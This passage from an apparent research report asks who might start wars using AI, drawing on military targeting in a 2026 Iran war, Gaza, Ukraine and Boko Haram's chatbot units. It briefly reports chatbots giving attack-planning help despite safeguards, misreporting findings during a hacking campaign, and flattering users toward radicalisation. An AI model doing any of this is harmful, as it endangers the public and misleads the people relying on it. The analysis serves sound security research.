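Brian Jenkins, an analyst of terrorism, once observed that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. *CBRN Terrorism*, an interim threat assessment, recounts that by the 1990s he thought some wanted both. His original point still describes groups with political goals. A movement that wants independence or a share of power eventually needs others to negotiate with it, and a massacre makes that harder.

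Supporters also impose limits, because they supply a group's money, recruits and hiding places and can withdraw them. When the Real IRA, an Irish republican splinter group, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh in 1998, Irish nationalists were so outraged that the group declared a ceasefire within weeks. In 2005 Zawahiri wrote to Zarqawi that his attacks on Shia civilians and his filmed beheadings were reducing support for the movement. Zarqawi carried on, so the threat of losing support does not restrain every group.

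Leaders also want their organisations to survive. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel responded with a month of war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known what would follow. Even Islamic State, which expected an apocalyptic battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq and named its magazine after it, gave up the town in 2016 without much of a fight.

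Hamas is the main counterexample. It had a political programme, a population to govern and much to lose, but it still attacked Israel. Its leaders may have expected more help from their allies or a weaker Israeli response. They may also have thought that their cause was fading and that a catastrophe was better than being forgotten. Political aims and supporters make a group less likely to seek a war, but we can't rely on them to prevent one when the group's leaders are desperate or mistaken.

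Some people lack these restraints altogether. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argued in *Agential Risks* (2016) that researchers had paid too much attention to dangerous technologies and too little to who would use them. In this and later work, Torres described several types of people who would destroy humanity if they had the means. Apocalyptic believers, such as Aum's leaders, think that destruction will bring about a better world. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Some people who believe that only suffering matters conclude that ending all life would be a kindness. Torres also included people with personal hatreds, such as Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school killers of 1999, who wrote that he wanted to kill everyone.

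These people have no negotiations to spoil, and often no supporters to lose or future to protect. Deterrence has little effect on someone who expects to die, and concessions would not satisfy someone who wants nothing a government can give. Accelerationists are a mixed case because they want a political result, but many act alone or in small online networks where killing more people earns them more admiration.

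Most people who have written that they want humanity dead never hurt anyone. Those who killed mostly attacked people nearby with ordinary weapons. A sceptic would say that their statements were fantasy and that their real targets were schoolmates or colleagues. By Torres's reasoning, they may have done only what they could, and a shooting doesn't show what the same person would have done with something far more powerful. The historical record can't settle this, because no such person has ever had that option.

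A few militant groups have tried to kill on a mass scale. In 1972 police in Chicago uncovered a plan by two college students to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with people they chose. They had obtained some bacteria but needed help, and some of the people they recruited went to the authorities. If AGI could have done those recruits' work, the plan might have stayed secret for longer.

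## How governments use AI in war and covert operations now

Governments already use AI to fight and spy. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, gives fairly clear evidence on whether a government that has chosen war uses the strongest AI it can get, but very little on whether AI makes a government more likely to choose war.

### The stated reasons for attacking Iran

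President Trump announced the war in an address that CTV News published in full. He said his objective was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", and promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop the armed groups it sponsored and keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. He also listed Iranian wrongs going back to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished.

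Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a more openly preventive reason. He said Iran was moving its nuclear and missile work underground and that "if we do not stop them now, they will become invulnerable", according to the translation in Associated Press' *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). Fearon's declining state reasons the same way. Trump's list of grievances also suggests revenge, one of Lebow's four motives.

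Neither leader mentioned AI. Iran calls the war an act of aggression, and in November its ambassador to the United Nations complained that the attackers had turned AI into a tool of aggression.

### What Maven did

The main AI system that American forces used against Iran was the Maven Smart System, software that brings intelligence together on one screen and helps officers choose targets. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to search drone footage automatically. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then took over. By 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

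Maven's image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video from drones and satellites. When an officer picks one, the software compares the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, based on their distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result in the same system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting team, which had more than 2,000.

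In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask the combined system to list one kind of target, such as radar stations, in order of importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

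American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to military fact sheets cited by Defense One (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets struck by March 28, and the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), dates the 13,000 total to the end of the first month, about a week too early.

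It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. But General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, so AI did not draw up the first day's list overnight. Fast analysis probably mattered most for the targets that American forces found and struck in real time, which made up about 4,000 of the 13,000, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

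The United States used the strongest AI it had. Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where few others were available. In June, the administration also told a court that Elon Musk's Grok had helped enable the strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The administration was defending Musk's data centre at the time, so it had a reason to play up Grok's role.

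The Pentagon also used Maven in real operations before the technology was reliable. American forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Maven has improved a good deal since then.

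### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts range from about 150 to 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's regime. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis indicating that the school was inside the base's compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

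An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. These details come from officials who spoke to American reporters about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

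People still disagree about how much to blame AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. A reviewer who saw only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The two accounts are compatible. People supplied bad data, software passed it along quickly, and each may have depended on the other to catch the mistake.

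Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to hit a school, so Minab is poor evidence about willingness to kill civilians. The aftermath is more relevant. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school site, but four months later the administration had neither accepted blame nor released its findings. Members of Congress quoted by Egypt Independent said that an investigator submitted a first version of the report in April and that CENTCOM held on to it. If a government faces few consequences for such mistakes, it has less reason to slow down.

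### What the bombing achieved

When a ceasefire took hold in April, the White House declared victory and said the campaign had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's defence industry. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by an institute that favours a hard line on Iran, was already reporting possible gaps between the war's aims and its results. The US and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war. That month, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. That seems too harsh about Iran's navy, since CENTCOM had counted more than 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed.

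By late November the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. American and Israeli strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, but his son had succeeded him, and the regime that Trump had invited Iranians to overthrow was still in power.

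US forces found targets quickly enough. In July CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic bombing, this time with AI's help. Officers could use Maven to help decide what to hit next, but it could not predict whether the strikes would make Iran give in.

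### Did AI make the war more likely?

The best account of the decision is a reconstruction by New York Times reporters, published in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On February 11, in the White House Situation Room, Netanyahu told Trump that Iran was ripe for regime change. He also predicted that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz or attack its neighbours, according to The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM's prewar regime change forecast was 'farcical'*.

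American intelligence officials reviewed the plan the next day. According to The News, they thought the United States could kill Iran's leaders and destroy much of its military, but they dismissed regime change as unrealistic. The head of the CIA called it "farcical". Caine warned that a major war would use up American weapons stocks and that the strait would be hard to secure. Trump expected a short war and went ahead.

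There is no public evidence that anyone showed Trump an AI forecast before he decided to go to war with Iran. Such a forecast might well have given him reasons not to. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* includes an AI-written assessment that gave a rapid Iranian collapse a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate under hardliners 35–45%. This resembles what the CIA had told Trump, whose decision overrode the agency's assessment. Marcus argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that nobody should rely on AI to plan a war or predict its outcome, partly because chatbots tend to flatter their users. A chatbot might therefore encourage a leader who wants a war.

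AI could also have had a less direct influence by making leaders overconfident. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised an "AI-first" strategy a month before the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. But Feldstein was giving an outsider's opinion, and it explains why leaders misjudged the war's progress at least as well as why they started it.

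*Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, traces Trump's confidence to an earlier success. On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration presented the raid as law enforcement, while Venezuela's government called it military aggression. American forces reportedly used Claude in that operation too, through a Palantir system, though nobody has said publicly what it did. If Claude helped the raid succeed, and that success made Trump more willing to attack Iran, then AI helped bring about the war. But the raid also depended on commandos, aircraft and months of preparation, and it might have succeeded without a language model. Even without AI, leaders have often expected wars to be short, as Vladimir Putin did in Ukraine in 2022.

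A third possibility is that AI made the war look less damaging to the United States, since in the bargaining model lower losses for an attacker make war more attractive. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that, according to the head of the US Air Force's special operations command, AI had cut the time needed to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Yet Trump told Americans on the first day that some of their troops might die, and Caine's warning was about weapons stocks, which faster targeting would use up sooner. By the time of the June memorandum, the war had cost the United States $113 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*. AI may still have influenced the decision, but on present evidence Trump's confidence and Netanyahu's persuasion are enough to explain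 it.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Israel was using AI to generate targets in Gaza by 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day, compared with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced. In the war after the Hamas attack of October 2023, a system called the Gospel recommended buildings to strike, and another, called Lavender, picked out people to target.

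In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an AI system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that checks had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

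Israel went to war because of the Hamas attack, and it would surely have done so without these systems. According to the same officers, commanders also decided that they could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant. AI supplied enough names for the army to apply that rule thousands of times. In earlier campaigns, Israel's air force had sometimes run short of targets, which gave its leaders one practical reason to stop. A system that keeps adding targets removes that reason, so AI may do more to prolong wars than to start them, although in Iran the list of targets ran down anyway.

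Most of the AI used in the war in Ukraine was introduced after the war began. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have fitted drones with image recognition that can steer them over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself.

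Fully automatic targeting still works badly at the front. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said it detected less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Ukraine has nevertheless kept developing it to defend itself, and Russia to continue its invasion, so a government's use of AI weapons is weak evidence of its aims.

Methods that work in one war also spread to others. In *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, Recorded Future judges that Russia's support for Iran makes it more likely that techniques refined in Ukraine contributed to Iranian drone attacks, though nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects American and Israeli reliance on military AI to push competitors to develop their own.

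### Spying with a rival country's AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had caught a hacking group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

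If Anthropic was right, a state-linked group was willing to hand most of a covert operation to AI that still made basic mistakes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The group also used a product that an American company could monitor, which is how it was caught. It evidently accepted the risk of exposure in order to use a more capable system, a trade-off that a government with its own copy of an AGI would not face.

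But this was espionage, which governments carry out against one another all the time without going to war. The operators apparently wanted information, and there is no sign that they tried to cause physical destruction, as Stuxnet did in Iran, or economic damage, as NotPetya did. AI made the espionage cheaper, but nothing in the case suggests that it made the sponsor more aggressive. Similarly, Recorded Future finds that AI almost certainly improved Iran's hacking and sped up its propaganda during the 2026 war, which Iran's enemies had begun.

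### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the United States attacked Iran, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which dated from July 2025, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

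On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave them six months to do so. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required its other contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. The war with Iran began the next day, and *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reported that American forces used Claude in it despite the order.

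The government soon began arranging replacements. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all agreed to provide their AI on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not just switch to another model, because fitting one into classified systems took a lot of work. He promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm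 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm.

The government had a serious argument, because elected officials answer to voters for how a country fights, and a private company that could alter or withdraw a system in mid-campaign would hold power nobody gave it. The government's response was still severe, since it could have ended the contract without restricting Anthropic's business with other contractors. A supplier's limits are thus a weak barrier to a government that has other suppliers and legal power over all of them, though the limits can cause delays that might matter in a crisis.

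The dispute did not test whether a supplier could prevent a war, because neither of the two uses Anthropic had objected to was an attack on another country. If every leading developer had refused to help plan the bombing of Iran, the government would have had to force one of them to help, use weaker AI or fight without AI. It could probably have fought without AI, given the years of planning that Caine described.

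### From present AI to AGI

These cases are most informative about access and preference, two of the four factors in how likely an actor is to start a war with AGI. A powerful government that is already fighting will get the best AI it can and use it, even if the AI makes frequent mistakes and its maker objects. We have little reason to expect more restraint with AGI, which would make fewer mistakes and be useful for more of the work. This does not apply to every government, because many have no leading AI company on their territory and would depend on a foreign supplier or on models that anyone can download.

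The cases are much weaker evidence about aim. If the United States would use Maven in any war it fought, then its use in the Iran war is not evidence about whether AI made the government more willing to start that war. Better evidence would come from comparing similar crises in which leaders had more or less confidence in their AI, including crises that ended peacefully. The peaceful ones are harder to study because, if an AI analysis ever persuaded a leader to call off an attack, the record is probably classified.

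AGI would also do different work from Maven and Lavender, which help people decide what to strike once a war has begun. An AGI as capable as a good general staff could advise on whether to fight at all, how the enemy would respond and what a settlement might look like. If many wars begin because leaders are too optimistic, honest advice would prevent some of them. It would encourage others, when the AGI found a plan likely to work that human officers had missed. Better advice may not be enough, though, since Trump went ahead in Iran despite correct warnings from his own officials about the strait and the regime's survival.

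Governments will also draw lessons from how these wars turn out. A leader who thinks the plan for Iran was bad may hesitate before the next war, but one who thinks the plan was good and the AI too limited may expect a better result with AGI.

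## How militant groups use AI now

Militant groups have nothing like Maven. Most have the same chatbots as everyone else, and until recently researchers thought the groups used them mainly to make propaganda. In December 2025, *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) described groups that were experimenting with AI "even if they aren't sure exactly what to do with it". A study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, published seven months later, described a much more organised effort.

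### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009 and has split into two rival factions. One, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network. The other is usually called JAS, the initials of its Arabic name. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

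Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who had studied the group for almost a decade, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* in July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, according to her later article *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, most of the AI use the former members described was in 2023 and 2024, and one account extended into 2025.

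Former members said that both factions had set up special units to question chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the units also trained commanders and managed paid accounts with several AI companies, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. The products included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who relayed the answers.

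Much of the knowledge of how to use AI came from abroad. Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) retells a former commander's account of a session where he saw OpenAI's logo for the first time, as dozens of men watched a big screen and "the white guys" coached them. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares skills across its network, but the evidence for this comes from one country.

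The factions used AI before operations to plan attacks, improve their bombs, and identify and maintain captured weapons. They asked it for tactical advice during the fighting and used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

ISWAP also used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, so that its fighters could jump the trenches around army bases. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The leaders evidently thought a new tactic was worth many of their own men's lives, so leaders like these seem unlikely to refuse AGI just because it might make mistakes.

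### How reliable the testimony is

The AI units very probably existed, although all of these accounts come from people who left the group. Defectors may exaggerate to impress a researcher, and a former bomb-maker might overstate how much AI helped him. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were well placed to know about an AI unit but may have overrated its importance. But Juelich spoke to each interviewee about twice on average, and members of rival factions gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

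How much AI helped Boko Haram is far less certain. The study doesn't measure the effect, and it doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The group also had foreign trainers and about fifteen years of fighting experience by then. A commander who loses 60 of 200 men might decide to send fewer next time without AI advice.

The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. ASIS International reports that AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. But the models have become far more capable, so the study could overstate or understate what such a group can get from AI today.

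### Openness to mass-casualty weapons

Some former members told Juelich that the group "had previously considered mass-casualty weapons". HSToday's summary says some said they were open to such weapons themselves. Leaders considering these weapons would be stronger evidence of the group's willingness than a former member's opinion, but neither report says how seriously the group considered them or whether anyone started work. ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Juelich found that their use of AI remained conventional.

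Two factions with trained staff and six chatbots apparently used the chatbots for help with trenches, captured guns and ordinary bombs. They may have preferred weapons they knew, as Islamic State did even after it had made chemical ones. It's also possible that the chatbots didn't help enough with anything more ambitious, or that the leaders hid such work from the people Juelich later met. We can't tell from the study which of these explanations apply, and only the first is about willingness.

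*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also argues that groups with close ties to local people have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they could lose local support. Boko Haram's factions differ in how they treat local people. ISWAP broke away in 2016 partly because JAS's leader, Abubakar Shekau, was killing so many Muslim civilians, and it has since tried to tax and govern villagers whom JAS would more often rob. If the argument is right, JAS has less reason than ISWAP to avoid a massacre, yet both factions set up AI units.

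Adopting AI is therefore weak evidence of what a group is willing to do with it. Suppose one militant group in 20 would start a catastrophic war if it could. If 90% of those groups and 90% of the others adopt AI, a group that has adopted it still has a 5% chance of being willing to start such a war. Even if only 60% of the others adopt AI, the chance rises to just 7% or so.

Better AI would make willingness matter more. In a report on biosecurity quoted by ADF Magazine, Steph Guerra of RAND argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group is harder to stop that way and may be more easily deterred by higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught. Neither would do much to deter a group as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo.

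### What Islamic State and al-Qaeda make of AI

In an October 2026 Newsweek Japan article, *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか*, Sara Harmouch compares how the two best-known jihadist movements think about AI. She studied their propaganda, manuals and strategic writing, along with recorded uses of AI by their affiliates and supporters. Both use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning, but they ask different questions about it.

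Islamic State's supporters mostly treat AI as a tool to master quickly. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters spread a fake, AI-generated news broadcast celebrating the killings. An essay in the magazine of the movement's Afghan branch called AI literacy a religious duty for every Muslim, arguing that people who don't understand a technology their enemies already use are vulnerable. Bin Laden once called acquiring unconventional weapons a religious duty too, but al-Qaeda then spent very little on them, so such language is a weak guide to a movement's priorities. The training received by ISWAP, Islamic State's West African branch, is better evidence that the movement is serious about AI.

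Some al-Qaeda supporters also ask whether AI changes the nature of war. In 2025 a media foundation that supports al-Qaeda translated Western strategic writing on AI and cyberwar into Arabic and published it as a six-part series on the "jurisprudence of war". Harmouch notes that the series often returns to human will, patience and political purpose. Al-Qaeda has always relied on endurance to defeat enemies with better technology.

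A movement that believes this may be slower to entrust a war to a machine. But supporters produced the series, and choosing which Western essays to translate isn't the same as deciding policy. Al-Zawahiri became interested in chemical and biological weapons because al-Qaeda's enemies kept discussing them, so an interest in what Western strategists write about AI is not entirely reassuring. Harmouch stresses that the two movements use AI in much the same ways, but suggests that their different outlooks could affect which tools they adopt next and what they use them for.

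### Plots in which a chatbot helped

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. The paper counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The researchers, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, left out the much larger number of cases in which extremists used AI only for propaganda, because they wanted to know whether it helped people prepare attacks.

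*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* begins with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police said he had allegedly used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but gave few details. The paper also lists attacks and foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria, and notes that security agencies often don't say how the plotters used it. Researchers therefore find the cases that police or prosecutors choose to describe. A plotter who asked a chatbot a few questions and then gave up would rarely appear among them.

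Plots of this kind increased considerably during 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber described in *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But nearly everyone used chatbots more that year. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year, and the share who use chatbots rises from 20% to 60%. The number of AI-assisted plots triples, even though nobody has become more willing to attack. To show that AI had increased willingness, researchers would need to find more plots in total, or people who would not have plotted without it.

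One attacker came close to the type of person Torres had warned about, who would end all life to end suffering. In May 2025 a man who objected to people being born without their consent blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. According to prosecutors, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Although his beliefs were extreme enough to condemn all of humanity, he attacked a single building, possibly because he did not want to do more or lacked the means.

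In November 2025 a cell linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch carried out the attack most likely to lead to war, a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi that killed more than a dozen people. India had fought Pakistan that May after the Pahalgam attack, but it did not strike in the weeks after the Delhi explosion. Harmouch reports that, according to Indian investigators, an engineer in the cell had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) also describes the cell's use of ChatGPT. The research that investigators described was about explosives, not how to provoke a war.

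In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported that its covert testers had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce "viable" attack plans (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The GAO's test is evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how many people want such plans.

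### Whether AI can create the aim

So far, the people in these cases seem to have wanted violence before they consulted AI. ICCT cites research suggesting that chatbots can also influence what people want, because their design tends to reinforce radicalisation. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user for as long as they want to talk could strengthen a grievance that friends would have argued against.

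In the best-known case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot, which he regarded as his girlfriend. But he had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably strengthened an aim he already had. A militant group's leaders have advisers and rivals to argue with, so they may be less susceptible than a lonely teenager. A chatbot might still flatter them into overconfidence, as it might a president.

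AI could also give people new reasons for violence. ICCT mentions research on how job losses and social isolation might create grievances, and how data centres and the heads of AI companies might become targets. A movement against AI might attack AI companies without wanting a war, and it might refuse to use AI.

### A threat that institutions imagined first

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, two UN bodies published *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a report on how terrorists might use AI. It drew on published material and a meeting of experts, since there was little actual use to study. Some security scholars argue that reports like this help create the threat they describe. They say institutions imagine what terrorists could do with AI and present the result as neutral expertise, which governments then use to justify exceptional powers, including AI surveillance, without much political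 debate.

This criticism is right about the early years, when writers discussed "AI-enabled terrorism" with few cases to point to. The term can still cover both a teenager who asked a chatbot one question and a 20-person unit with its own budget. One article on terrorist plots includes the man accused of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, who had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire. Counting such cases makes the threat look larger without adding any evidence about militant groups.

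Juelich's interviews weaken the criticism that such threats are merely imagined, because her sources described what they had done themselves, but the criticism remains strong for the worst scenarios. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a first major cyber, chemical or biological attack carried out with AI's help as credible but still to come, and makes nine testable predictions about it. Testable predictions are a good answer to the criticism, but scholars who object to exceptional powers could reply that governments may adopt such powers long before anyone can check the predictions.

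Subrahmanian (2026) is more cautious than Juelich. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by CSIS, he judges that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight". He expects it to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier for extremists, while also giving governments better tools against them. Harmouch finds this convincing but thinks it leaves open whether different groups see the technology the same way.

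Nothing Juelich found contradicts CSIS's view that militants' methods would stay familiar, although she calls AI-assisted terrorism "a present and growing reality". She found militants using AI as an "operational assistant". Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her own research showed the same preference for practical help over futuristic weapons (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Boko Haram took up AI faster than most specialists expected, but used it to continue the war it was already fighting. CSIS may underestimate how quickly militants adopt AI, since one network trained leaders of an insurgency to use it within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

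### Taking advice and handing over a war

Boko Haram's leaders showed little reluctance to use AI, but a unit asked it the questions and commanders decided what to do with the answers. The leaders wouldn't let their own fighters use a chatbot, so they might find it hard to hand a war plan to AGI. They would have to tell it what they really wanted and give it some control over money, messages and fighters.

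Militant groups might also decide that AGI was safer than people, because it could do some of the work of members who might defect. Juelich could write her study because 27 members left and talked. But OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that they look for dangerous users and act against them, so a group that planned a war with a company's AGI would risk exposing the whole plan unless it ran its own copy. DeepSeek already publishes models that anyone can download.

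Whether AI advises or commands matters less for catalytic war, in which a group provokes two governments into fighting each other, because the group has no army to run. It may need only a few attackers, convincing false evidence of who was responsible and a good guess about how the victim will respond. An AI adviser could help with all of that while the leaders made every decision. A group that already asks AI what went wrong after an attack could just as easily ask which attack would provoke such a war.

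A militant group could also ask an AGI whether starting a war would help the group. An honest AGI might have warned Zarqawi that a civil war in Iraq would end badly for his group, but he ignored a similar warning from al-Zawahiri.

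## What declared aims, threats and a leader's past predict

Zarqawi wrote a private letter setting out his plan for a civil war in Iraq, then tried to carry it out. He had reason to be frank because he wanted the recipients' support. Governments and militant groups more often declare their aims in public, where they also hope to frighten enemies, please supporters or win concessions. Their declarations are still evidence of willingness, but the strength of that evidence depends on who else makes the same declarations.

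### How much a statement should change an estimate

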